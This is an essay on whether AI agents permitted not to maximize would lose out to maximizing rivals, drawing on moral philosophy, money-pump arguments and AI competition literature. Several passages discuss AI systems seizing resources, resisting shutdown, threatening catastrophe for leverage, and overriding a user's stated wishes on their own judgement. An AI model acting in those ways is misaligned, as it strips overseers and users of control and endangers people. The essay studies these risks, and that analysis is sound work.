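# Would Maximizing AI Agents Outcompete Agents That Are Morally Permitted Not to Maximize?

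## Maximizing, moral latitude and what it means to be outcompeted

In decision theory and economics, a maximizer is an agent that always chooses the act it expects to score highest on a single measure, such as profit or human welfare. Ordinary morality does not require people to maximize. Most people think that someone who keeps their promises and hurts nobody may spend an evening or a month's savings on themselves, even if the time or money would do more good elsewhere. Philosophers use the term "moral option" for a moral permission to choose an act that is impartially worse than an available alternative.

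The difference has begun to matter for artificial intelligence because AI systems now plan and carry out long tasks as agents, and developers train them on written principles that may or may not include moral options. An agent with latitude is an AI agent whose principles include such options and which sometimes uses them. It might be safer than a maximizer, since its principles don't push it to get the most out of every situation. But it might also lose customers and computing power to maximizing rivals until they displace it, and its safety would then no longer protect anyone.

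### Moral options and Scheffler's rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives the example of Ana, who can spend a free evening watching television or volunteering at the food bank. Standard consequentialist views hold that the right act is always the one with the best results for everyone taken together. On these views, watching television is wrong, and so is volunteering if Ana could do more good by delivering medical aid abroad. Most people find this too harsh. They think volunteering would be admirable but that Ana does nothing wrong by staying in.

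How much good may she leave undone? The best-known answer comes from Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, who proposed what he called an agent-centred prerogative. Each agent may count its own interests for more than other people's, up to some multiple M. It may then decline the best act whenever

impartial loss ≤ M × the cost the agent spares itself.

Suppose M = 10 and the shift at the food bank would lower Ana's well-being by 5 units, so the limit is 50. She may stay home if that leaves the world 30 units worse off, but she must go if the food bank is desperate that night and the loss would be 80. These verdicts depend on M. At M = 2 the limit drops to 10 and she has to go on both nights, while at M = 100 she could stay home on both. Scheffler fixed no value for M and called the mathematical precision artificial. A later essay in the same book words the rule slightly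 differently, comparing Ana's loss with the loss to other people rather than to the world as a whole. The world's total includes the 5 units she keeps by staying home, so a world loss of 30 means that others lose 35, and the verdicts on 30 and 80 stand. Only cases near the limit change. For example, a world loss of 48 passes the original test, but others then lose 53, which is too much.

This rule permits restraint but never requires it, so the agent may always do the best act. Scheffler stresses that someone whose own project is to do as much good as possible may pursue it without limit. Being permitted to hold back also doesn't settle whether the agent should. Harman (2015), in *Morality Within the Realm of the Morally Permissible*, describes a student in a hostel who hears a stranger crying and can either walk past or ask what is wrong. Walking past is permissible, but Harman argues that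 moral reasons can still make a permissible act a mistake, as when people tell a friend "you don't have to, but you should". An AI agent could reason in the same way, letting small contests go and competing hard when much is at stake.

Scheffler's rule can even require an AI agent to compete. Suppose the agent could spare itself a loss of 5 by leaving a contract to a dangerous rival, whose success would make the world 1,000 units worse. That exceeds the limit, which is still 50, so the agent must compete, as long as it can do so without breaking a separate prohibition.

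The rule is weaker against gradual losses. If an agent concedes a hundred small contests, each time saving itself 5 while the world loses 30, every concession is permissible. The whole series is also permissible, because the total loss of 3,000 is less than ten times the total saving of 500. An agent could gradually give away a market without breaking the rule, unless it also counted the consequences of losing that market.

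This is hard to apply to AI because it is unclear what counts as a cost to an AI system. If the system has no welfare, the right-hand side of the rule is zero and the system has no latitude. Designers would have to put something else there, perhaps the cost to the user the agent is working for. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy base certain options on freedom rather than cost, such as the freedom to choose a career that does slightly less good. That idea might be easier to apply to AI.

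Lazar (2019), in *Accommodating Options*, separates agent-favouring options, which let people prefer their own interests, from agent-sacrificing options, which let them give up more than others gain. Scheffler's rule does not cover the second kind. For example, a person may give someone else nine units of good rather than keep ten. An AI does something similar when it leaves resources with humans even though it could use them slightly better itself. That is surely closer to what people worried about safety want than an AI that stops work to pursue its own interests.

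### Constraints are a different matter

A moral constraint prohibits a kind of act, such as lying, even when the act would have better results. Unlike an option, which adds to what an agent may do, a constraint takes away from it. Both can hurt a competitor, but an agent with an option can still take a gain whenever it decides the gain is worth having, while an agent with a constraint against lying cannot take a gain that depends on a lie, however large.

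Much of the worry about competition is about moral constraints. Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) lists them among the handicaps that good values may carry, because a rival will lie, cheat and steal when the good agent won't. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, likewise expects at least one unaligned AI to cut ethical corners that aligned AIs will not. Both may be right, but the success of liars against honest agents is little evidence about whether agents that sometimes settle for less lose to agents that never do. An agent can have constraints without any latitude to settle for less. An AI built on W. D. Ross's moral theory, for example, would be forbidden to kill, lie or break promises, and required to do the most good it could within those limits.

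The reverse combination, latitude without constraints, is harder to defend. Shelly Kagan raised this objection against Scheffler. Most people believe that they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. A multiple M large enough to allow that refusal would also seem to allow someone to kill a rich uncle for an inheritance of $10,000, since the rule compares the sizes of losses and ignores who causes them. Scheffler replied that the two losses are not equal, because a normal person who kills for money also suffers horror, guilt and probably prison, and so gives up much less by refraining. He saw that this reply is weak when the killer has no qualms, and went on to consider an outright ban on harming others for one's own ends. An AI agent may well have no such qualms. Latitude for AI therefore needs to come with constraints, and a realistic agent with latitude will have the competitive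 disadvantages of both.

Writers on AI safety have often emphasized constraints. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues for training absolute prohibitions into AI systems, partly because they would help keep the systems corrigible (open to human correction). Developers can also write both constraints and options, which are permissions not to do the most good, into one document. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) drafted four short constitutions and trained versions of a small language model, Mistral 7B, on answers revised to fit each. Article II of their deontological constitution, based on the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results, forbids murder, torture and coercion. Article IV permits agents to pursue personal ends even where another act would do more good. The consequentialist constitution makes promoting or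 maximizing the good the test of a right act, though a later article allows softer versions. Each model learned from 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half responses to harmful requests, such as how to ruin a co-worker's reputation. Responses to harmful requests give a model practice in applying the prohibitions but almost none in declining the best act, so the experiment is better evidence that written constraints can shape a model than that written options can.

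### Three maximizers that people confuse

"The maximizer" in these debates is at least three different agents.

An agent that maximizes the impartial good works as hard as it can and spends what it gets on whatever helps the most, such as hospitals or clean water. An agent that maximizes a client's profit takes every advantage its instructions don't rule out, legal or illegal, and hands the money to the client, who may spend it on luxuries. A growth maximizer tries to increase its own resources, power or number of copies, and uses everything it gains to gain more.

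An argument about one kind of maximizer often fails for another. A maximizer of the impartial good has no moral options, yet it too can lose to a growth maximizer. Carlsmith compares a utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible, with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. The two can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally use them. "Locusts", Carlsmith's name for agents that want only to grow and consume, never reach that final stage. The utilitarian must at some point stop growing and use its resources, or must keep something worth using, while the locust has to do neither. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang 2026) models the same pressure in an economy of AI farmers, where whatever a farmer gives to humans is no longer available for expansion.

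So removing an AI's latitude would eliminate one handicap, but growth maximizers could still outcompete it because it would still have the larger handicap of caring about something besides growth.

### Where latitude costs something

Consider an AI agent that buys parts for a manufacturer. Latitude can set it back in four ways:

- **Gains left untaken.** A supplier is in trouble and would accept 2% less. The agent doesn't press.
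- **Resources spent on other ends.** The agent puts some of its computing budget into a public project that earns its owner nothing.
- **Rivals spared.** It could drive a weakened competitor out of business with a few months of aggressive bidding. It holds back, and the competitor recovers.
- **Time lost.** It waits for a person to approve a step that it could have taken at once.

None of these disadvantages is unique to moral options. A constraint can also make an agent forgo gains, and a maximizer of the impartial good would also fund the public project. The size of the disadvantages is also uncertain. Kokotajlo thinks it plausible that AIs gain only a little by sacrificing what humans value, in which case the sacrifice decides the outcome only where competition is extremely intense.

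Engineers have been more pessimistic about agents designed to hold back. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind (2025) considers satisficers, which take the first action above some threshold, and quantilizers, which choose at random from the top few per cent of actions. It expects both to carry a "significant performance cost" because they limit planning and execution uniformly, and it doubts that the safety is worth the lost performance. This objection is strong against a system that does everything at less than full capacity, but weaker against an agent with latitude, which can work at full capacity on a cancer drug and still decline to crush a competitor.

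### What "outcompeted" can mean

In the plainest sense, a type of agent is outcompeted when nobody runs agents of that type any more. A shrinking share of wealth is a milder and more likely outcome. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth. One's wealth grows by 10% a year, and the other's grows by 9% because it spends a little on other ends. After a century the slower agent is more than 5,000 times richer than it was, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to about 29%. Whether that counts as defeat depends on what the wealth is for. The slower agent has done very well if it wants to fund medical research, but if it must outbid or outgun its rival, its position is weak and getting weaker.

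The third sense is loss of influence over what matters. Carlsmith separates labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values protect. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. Human workers could therefore lose nearly every job to AI while human values went on directing the economy. The opposite could also happen, and counting agents would not reveal it. Agents with latitude might survive in large numbers, answering customers' questions and booking their flights, while growth maximizers decided where the power stations and armies went.

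Kokotajlo distinguishes three kinds of competitiveness, and which matters most depends on how events unfold. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is about as cheap to build and run, and date-competitive if developers can have it ready about as soon. If the first sufficiently capable system improves itself so fast that its owners gain a decisive lead, almost only the date matters, and a project that is twice as capable at half the price but 100 days late will lose. In an economy that billions of AI agents come to dominate over several decades, performance and cost decide the outcome, and Kokotajlo expects the values of the most popular designs to shape the future. In a long struggle among a few powerful factions, the quality of strategic advice matters most and its price matters little.

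Which uses of latitude put an agent at a serious disadvantage depends on how long the competition lasts. Waiting for human approval could make an agent lose a 100-day race, but would barely matter over decades. Spending money on other ends makes little difference in 100 days, but the loss becomes serious after compounding for a generation.

### The safety claim and the argument against it

The claim at issue is that a highly capable AI is more likely to leave people alive and in control if its principles let it settle for less than the highest score on its measure. On this view, an AI that always takes the highest-scoring act will tend toward extreme acts, such as seizing resources or resisting shutdown, whenever they raise the score. An AI that can settle for less would not need to take them.

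There is decent support for the first half. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the usual argument that survival, power and self-improvement help with almost any goal, so an agent that maximizes reward has a motive to seek them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer's true preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent maximizes an approximation that scores only outcomes. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent produces a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true preferences. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, an AI that takes random actions on an electricity grid's software will struggle to get any change accepted, while a highly capable one can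 reorganize the whole grid around a slightly wrong target.

The second half is less well supported. Marklund and colleagues show that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields valuable results. A moral option, however, leaves the agent free to use all its abilities on a project of its own, and whether that is safe depends on the project and the constraints around it. Moral principles can even add dangers. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that many deontologists think causing harm is much worse than failing to give a benefit. An AI that took this asymmetry seriously might decide that helping to create people is wrong, because every new life contains some pain, and might act against humans to avoid being their tool in creating more. Latitude therefore seems to help with safety without coming close to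 guaranteeing it.

The outcompetition argument grants that latitude makes an AI safer and holds that the gain cannot last:

1. Agents with latitude sometimes hold back, and rivals can exploit them when they do.
2. Agents with latitude cannot make up the lost ground by copying their rivals' methods.
3. In markets, agents that earn or save less lose their share of wealth to agents that earn or save more.
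4. In bargaining and conflict, an agent that is willing to settle for less ends up with less.
5. The AI systems that put the most into growth get copied and expanded the fastest, so a small disadvantage compounds from one generation of systems to the next.
6. Other agents do not make unrestrained behaviour costly enough to cancel its advantage.
7. Developers, buyers and governments will not pay what it takes to keep the latitude.
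8. Therefore agents with latitude will dwindle until they have little influence, and the safety they offered will go with them.

The steps of the argument depend on one another less than their numbering suggests. Exploitation, market selection, bad bargains and faster copying are separate ways that agents permitted not to maximize could be outcompeted, and one alone could be enough. These agents could avoid that outcome by adopting their rivals' methods, through enforcement by other agents, or with support from people who value restraint. The argument succeeds only if all three of these defenses fail.

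## Whether rivals can exploit an agent that does not maximize

The most direct way to beat an agent with latitude would be to trade with it until it had nothing left. Many writers on AI safety have believed that any agent that doesn't act as if it were maximizing some single measure will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards. They argue that capable agents won't keep making such trades, because an agent that does will either run out of resources or be fixed, by itself or its developers, so that it maximizes. If they are right, competition will eliminate latitude even if nobody wants it to.

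### How a money pump works

The classic example of an exploitable agent has circular preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a professor with three possible contracts. The professor prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays much more, but prefers the associate post to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each promotion brings more prestige for slightly less pay. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract again and $60 less, and the dean can start over.

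A rival may be able to exploit an agent that is permitted not to maximize, even if the agent's preferences are not circular. Suppose an AI agent manages resources for a research charity. It holds 1,010 hours of computing time for cancer research, which it prefers to 1,000 hours. It could also use a set of flood records to improve flood warnings. It can't rank flood warnings against cancer research, so it treats the records as an acceptable alternative to either amount of computing time. A rival offers the records for the 1,010 hours, and the agent accepts. The rival then offers 1,000 hours for the records, and the agent accepts again, leaving it with 10 fewer hours than it started with.

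The rival can repeat this, but not forever. If the agent finds the records acceptable in place of anything from 800 to 1,200 hours, 21 rounds will bring it down to 800 hours, a loss of 210 hours. It would refuse to go lower, since it prefers the records to 790 hours.

This would not happen to an agent that valued the records at exactly 1,000 hours, because it would refuse to give 1,010 hours for them. The charity's agent still prefers neither option after one of them improves slightly. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and they call preferences with such gaps incomplete.

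### A rule that blocks the pump

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a simple fix in which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. The charity's agent turned down 1,010 hours when it swapped them for the records, so it refuses the offer of 1,000 hours and keeps the records. It has lost nothing by its own standards, and the rival has made an ordinary swap.

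Thornley proves that the rule never forces the agent to act against its own preferences if the agent knows in advance what trades are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z). Suppose the agent gives up X to reach a later choice between Y and Z. Because it looks ahead, it does this only if Y or Z is no worse than X. Suppose also that the rule excludes Y for being worse than X, so the agent has to take Z although it prefers Y. Then it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so it also prefers X to Z. But if both options are worse than X, the agent would not have given up X in the first place.

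The proof fails when something unexpected happens. Suppose a disk failure damages the records after the swap, and the agent would now rather have 1,000 hours than keep them. Both options are worse than the 1,010 hours it gave up, so the rule forbids both. A practical version would need an exception for such cases. The disk failure would also have hurt a maximizer that had made the same swap.

Following the rule also requires memory, though not much for a single agent. Once it has turned down 1,010 hours, it can forget that it turned down 900. Remembering is harder for a company that runs thousands of copies of one agent. A rival could trade the records to one copy for 1,010 hours, then trade 1,000 hours to another copy to get the records back. Each copy would have obeyed the rule, but their owner would have lost 10 hours. To prevent this, the copies would have to share a list of what they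 had turned down.

The agent's larger loss is its freedom to choose. If it chooses the records over 1,200 hours, it can never afterwards choose fewer than 1,200 hours over the records. It already prefers any larger amount to the records, so from then on it behaves exactly like an agent that values them at 1,200 hours.

### Whether the gaps survive

Some people expect this narrowing to continue until an agent's preferences are complete. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why not subagents* that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. Suppose the charity's agent holds 1,000 hours, and a trader will swap them for the records and then swap the records for 1,010 hours. Making both trades would gain the agent 10 hours. But if it vetoes any swap that looks bad on even one of its criteria, it will refuse the records and miss the gain. It would do better to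 commit in advance to accepting them, and enough such commitments would give it a complete ranking. Thornley replied that the problem is vetoing swaps without looking ahead. An agent that foresees the 1,010 hours can make both trades without ever deciding what the records are worth.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) supports this reply with a proof. It builds on Bradley (2015), who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality does not require complete preferences, only preferences with no cycle that includes a strict preference. Under Petersen's rule, an agent may choose any plan that its preferences currently allow, unless that plan was worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that agents following this rule avoid sure losses and don't pass up sure gains, even when they are uncertain about what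 will happen.

Petersen also doubts that the rule turns such agents into maximizers. A mule that can't rank hay against water can start out toward either. If it walks toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule has not come to prefer hay. The case is harder when an agent keeps meeting options it had never considered. Its choices can then narrow, but Petersen proves that some sets of options will stay unranked however many choices it faces.

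A proof that some preferential gaps always last is only partly reassuring, because it doesn't show that any particular gap will. Thornley has proposed using such gaps to build an AI that doesn't resist shutdown, and a designer who did this would need those particular gaps to last.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

People who think capable agents must maximize often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any other agent is open to sure losses. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this.

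The most famous is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It concerns expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent acts as if it maximized expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
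- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The theorem doesn't cover trades or losses. Other results do cover sure losses, but they don't show that an agent must maximize to avoid them. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they don't restrict the agent's preferences. The complete class theorem does link maximizing to avoiding dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

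What remains is the money-pump argument itself, and Gustafsson gives the most careful defence of it. Gustafsson accepts that the simple pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the victim may stop halfway and the trader will have made a plain swap. So Gustafsson designed a pump that is meant to force the agent's hand. In the charity's case, the agent starts with 1,010 hours and knows that it will get these offers in order, with the trading over as soon as it accepts one:

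1. Pay 10 hours and keep 1,000.
2. Pay 20 hours and keep 990.
3. Swap all 1,010 hours for the full flood records.
4. Swap all 1,010 hours for records with a year missing. If it refuses this too, it keeps its 1,010 hours.

The agent reasons backward from the final choice, where it might take the incomplete records because it can't rank them against 1,010 hours. To avoid that risk, it would accept the full records when the rival offered them. The 20-hour fee would then leave it choosing between 990 hours and the full records, which it also can't rank, so it might end up with 990. Refusing the 10-hour fee therefore risks an outcome worse than 1,000 hours and, on these predictions, can't lead to one the agent prefers. So the agent pays the 10 hours, although it could have kept all 1,010 by refusing every offer.

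Thornley's rule blocks this pump as well. An agent that has refused the full records won't accept incomplete ones, and an agent that has refused to keep 1,000 hours won't settle for 990. An agent that knows this about itself can safely turn everything down. Gustafsson objects that this makes no sense at the last offer, because the full records are no longer available by then and should have no bearing on the choice. Rabinowicz takes a middle position in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), holding that nobody can exploit an agent that sticks to its plans, but that rationality doesn't require an agent to do so.

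That middle position is enough for competition between AI systems. Gustafsson may be right that an ideally rational agent would ignore options it has lost, but developers can train an AI to follow Thornley's rule anyway. A rival gains nothing by proving that the agent's refusal was irrational. As long as the agent can foresee its trades, it can follow the rule without giving up anything it would prefer to have.

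Immunity to money pumps may also be less useful than the argument assumes. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every director is consistent. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and the last Z, X, Y, the board will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies still survive in harsh markets. To money-pump a board or an AI agent, a rival has to know the target's preferences, control the right goods and offer trades in the right order. Lying about the goods is usually easier, and it can also work against a perfectly consistent maximizer.

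### Maximizing something is not maximizing everything

Even if the coherence argument worked, it would support only the very weak conclusion that capable agents act as if they maximized some measure, without showing which one.

*My lab's small AI safety agenda* describes Heitzig's research on AI agents that don't optimize. A reader objected that an agent that refuses to trade in circles must have a goal that a utility function can describe. Heitzig answered that any program whose output is fixed by its input maximizes a function that scores an output 1 if the program would produce it and 0 if not. Even an agent that gave away all its money would maximize a function of this kind. Heitzig argued that describing an agent as a maximizer therefore doesn't show that it, or the process that trained it, searched for the maximum of anything.

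A less trivial measure can also leave most of the world alone. A chess program that considers only legal moves can beat every human player without trying to hack its opponent's computer. Similarly, an AI trader could score 1 for copying a profit maximizer whenever the maximizer would trade legally, 1 for making no trade whenever the maximizer would trade illegally, and 0 for any other act. This trader has a utility function, so rivals cannot money-pump it, and it matches the profit maximizer on every legal trade. It might be harder to train, since a developer can see profits every day while courts may take years to rule on a trade, but theorems about consistent preferences don't settle how much harder.

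So even the strongest version of the argument doesn't turn agents with latitude into growth maximizers.

### Moral options do not require gaps

The charity's agent was vulnerable because it couldn't rank its options, but an agent can be morally permitted to choose between several acts and still rank them all. Ana might prefer watching television this evening to volunteering at the food bank, and prefer volunteering to ironing. Morality permits her to watch television or to volunteer, which means that neither would be wrong, but she still has a complete ranking to guide what she does.

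An agent can regularly use its moral options and still have complete and transitive preferences. Suppose an agent scores each act by adding the good it does for the world to ten times the agent's own well-being, and always takes the highest-scoring act. If staying home saves Ana 5 units but does 30 units less good for the world, staying home scores higher by 50 − 30 = 20. If it does 80 units less good, going to the food bank scores higher by 30. These verdicts match those of Scheffler's rule at M = 10. This agent maximizes its own weighted score but often does less than the impartial best.

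This agent always chooses the act that scores highest on its own measure, so anyone who values latitude for safety's sake still faces the danger of extreme acts. Agents that do settle for less are more likely to have gaps in their preferences, or to pick arbitrarily among permissible acts, so they are the ones that need Thornley's rule.

### Avoiding exploitation is not the same as winning

A money pump leaves an agent worse off by its own standards, but an agent that avoids every such loss can still fall behind by a rival's standards. The purchasing agent that declines to press a struggling supplier for another 2% pays more than a profit maximizer would, though it hasn't traded in a circle or accepted something it ranks below an option it turned down. Rivals may therefore grow faster than an agent they cannot pump, or gain at its expense through threats and hard bargaining.

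## Whether an agent with latitude can copy the maximizer's strategy

An agent that is growing more slowly than a rival can start doing what the rival does. Moral options don't forbid this, since they never require restraint. The purchasing agent could press its suppliers for the last 2%, use its whole computing budget, and return to its other goals once it had caught up. If agents with latitude can always do this, maximizing gives their rivals no lasting advantage.

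### The strategy-stealing assumption

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who has it, so the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applied the idea to competition with AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain about as much influence. The influence must be flexible, meaning the group can decide later how to use it, because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

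Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI is, each of the hundred competitors can expect a hundredth of the total, so humans should end up with 99% of the influence. Christiano took this reasoning from Jessica Taylor, whose theorems cover only narrow classes of games. The same reasoning applies to agents with latitude. If they start with 60% of the wealth and compete as effectively as everyone else, they can expect to keep 60%.

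An agent with latitude can most plausibly copy the maximizer's strategy when that strategy is making money. An aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account. Other strategies are harder to copy. An agent that prefers to work with others who share its values gains more when there are many of them, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but not the reverse. The outcome therefore depends partly on how common agents with latitude are when the competition begins.

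Copying a rival can also make an agent unsafe, which the symmetry argument does not account for. If the fastest-growing rival seizes resources or resists shutdown, an agent that copies it completely will do the same, and will keep its share only by giving up its safety. A safe agent can copy only part of the strategy. It can match its rival's working hours and prices while refusing to sabotage anyone, but how well it competes will then depend on how much of the rival's growth came from sabotage.

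### Strategies that are hard to copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that developers may learn to build highly capable AI without learning to choose its goals. If every capable AI wanted to make paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for people who wanted paperclips. Similarly, if training turned every capable system into a maximizer regardless of its written principles, no agents with latitude would exist to copy the maximizer's strategy.

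Copying could fail in several other ways even if developers could choose an AI's goals. An AI that cares about people has to keep them alive, and a rival that doesn't care can threaten to release an engineered plague. If the AI's goal is to do whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect it by manipulating what the owner wants. The owner could avoid this by cutting off almost all contact with other people, but few would accept that. A rival made of machines could also be at a disadvantage, because it depends on power stations and chip factories that its opponents can damage.

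An agent that doesn't mind risking the destruction of the world can use dangerous technologies that cautious agents avoid. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because causing extinction on purpose seems far easier than causing it by accident. Threats are more worrying, because agents with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy everything unless they receive half. The agents with the other 99% can't copy that strategy without risking what they want to protect.

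AIs with simple, explicit goals might also find it easier to merge into one efficient coalition. Christiano thinks humans could respond with voting rules or lotteries. For example, ten groups could pool their resources and pick one group at random to control them. The winner would have the advantages of size, and each group's expected influence would stay the same.

The assumption can fail when agents care how they get their resources, and this is the failure closest to latitude. Christiano grants that an agent without such scruples could gain an advantage, and that strong scruples probably violate the assumption "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". The purchasing agent that spares a struggling supplier has a mild scruple of this kind. Christiano guesses that such preferences will mostly be compatible with gathering and defending resources, but isn't confident.

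Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to use as a starting point. That seems reasonable for strategies that only involve making and saving money. It is more doubtful for other strategies, because most of the failures on the list favour the less scrupulous side and could add up. Christiano's fallback is that a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad, but that relies on enforcement rather than on copying the minority's strategy.

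### Deference to users

An agent that defers to people may be unable to copy a rival even when it knows how. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, argued that respecting a user's short-term preferences is in basic tension with succeeding in the long run. A deferential AI will act on its user's mistakes, and unaligned rivals will take advantage of them. One common mistake is failing to understand a complicated strategy. If a rival's plan is too subtle for the user to follow, the user may never approve copying it.

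Christiano replied that the preferences in question are broad, more like an instruction to make money and keep the user in control of it than like "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable." An AI with the broad instruction could choose the business itself. Wei Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writings had described much narrower preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was using narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe and broad ones to argue that it would be competitive.

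Christiano said the narrow examples described AIs used as a step in training. The finished system would be more capable and would do what its user would want after careful reflection. Another commenter, Issa Rice, pointed out that people often change their minds when they reflect, so an AI that followed a user's reflective wishes might displease the user as they are now. Christiano expected a well-calibrated AI to be right on average when it decided not to defer.

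This reply makes the AI more competitive by letting it act on its own estimate of what the user would want on reflection. Suppose a user wants to sell half of a growing company to pay for a house. A strictly deferential AI sells, and the company falls behind. An AI that acts on its estimate might refuse, and it might be right, but the user then depends on its judgement being good and its motives being honest. Wei Dai's objection therefore doesn't show that deferential agents must lose, though it does show that some of their competitiveness comes from deferring less.

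### Unwanted races and rivals that want to race

Carlsmith's 2025 talk separates two problems that people often treat as one. One is the arms race, in which two countries each build missiles because the other does, though both would rather spend the money on something else. Both end up worse off than they could have been, so both have a reason to agree on limits. An agreement can still fail if neither can check that the other is complying, but neither wants it to fail. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make trustworthy commitments easier.

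The other problem arises when a rival's values give it an advantage. Suppose a civilization could reach the next galaxy 1% faster by burning all the resources of its current one. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer would both rather keep those resources, since each has a use for them, and they could agree not to burn them. One of Carlsmith's locusts wants only to reach the next galaxy, so it has no reason to join the agreement. The others could offer it resources to slow down, but it would use them to grow.

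An agent with latitude should therefore treat these rivals differently. Holding back can lead both sides to begin disarming in an ordinary arms race, but against a growth maximizer it just leaves more for the maximizer.

Carlsmith also distinguishes the cost of getting an AI to have the intended values from the cost of those values themselves. Better training methods could eliminate the first cost while leaving the second. Values can be costly in several ways besides ruling out lies and theft:

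- **Harmful methods.** The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent counts as a loss and its rival does not.
- **Reflection.** An agent that never stops to ask whether its methods are wrong may move faster, even if it would reject those methods on reflection.
- **Care about successors.** An agent that doesn't mind what its successors value can save the cost of checking.

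Liberal democracies have competed well over the past hundred years, but Carlsmith thinks that is too little evidence to show that decent arrangements win in general. He also admits that the argument is a little unfair, because whoever makes it can choose a rival that would have an advantage, and the real world might never produce that rival. But even without a pure growth maximizer, competition would still favor AIs that care more about growth if caring slightly more tends to make an AI grow slightly faster.

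If agreement can't restrain growth maximizers, the remaining options are to prevent anyone from creating them or to keep them from growing powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this kind of prevention but finds it frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they couldn't overthrow him. A government able to stop anyone anywhere from building a fast-growing AI could also suppress dissent or end experimentation. Carlsmith adds that a world of growth maximizers might be less bleak than it sounds, because they would have to be intelligent and keep learning, and they might be conscious. Still, Carlsmith thinks unlimited competition could turn out so badly that the world shouldn't simply accept it.

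### The cost of spending early

How far an agent with latitude falls behind depends heavily on when it spends its resources. Suppose it starts level with a maximizer that reinvests everything and grows by 10% a period. If the agent spends a fraction s of its return in every period, then after T periods

agent's wealth ÷ maximizer's wealth = ((1 + 0.1 × (1 − s)) ÷ 1.1)^T.

An agent that spends a tenth of its return gets the 9% growth and 29% share from the earlier example. The table compares this with other ways of spending. By period 290 the maximizer has grown about a trillionfold.

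| What the agent does | Share after 100 periods | Share after 290 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Spends nothing until growth has ended | 50% | 50% |
| Spends a thousandth of its return every period | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| Gives away a tenth of its wealth once, at the start | 47% | 47% |
| Spends a tenth of its return every period | 29% | 7% |
| Spends half of its return every period | 1% | 0.0001% |

Regular spending lowers the agent's share every period, not just once as a single gift does. The agent that spends a tenth of its return gives away about 614 times its starting wealth over the first 100 periods. If it had waited to spend, it would be richer by then by about 8,250 times its starting wealth.

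Christiano gives an example in which an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends everything on influencing the long-run future, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99% on it. The humans would then be spending 9.9% of the world's resources to the AI's 1%, which would give the AI about 9% of the long-run influence. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, which the majority could take back by taxing savers. The advantage is indeed one-time if people set the tenth aside and let it grow, but if they also keep withdrawing part of what it earns, the AI's advantage will keep increasing.

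Waiting looks like the best policy on these numbers. If the agent makes its gift of a tenth in period 100 instead of at the start, its share still falls to 47%, but the gift is almost 14,000 times larger. Waiting works well for an agent whose other ends are distant, such as filling other galaxies with happy people, but badly for many ordinary uses of latitude. For example, a supplier facing bankruptcy this month can't wait 100 periods for better terms.

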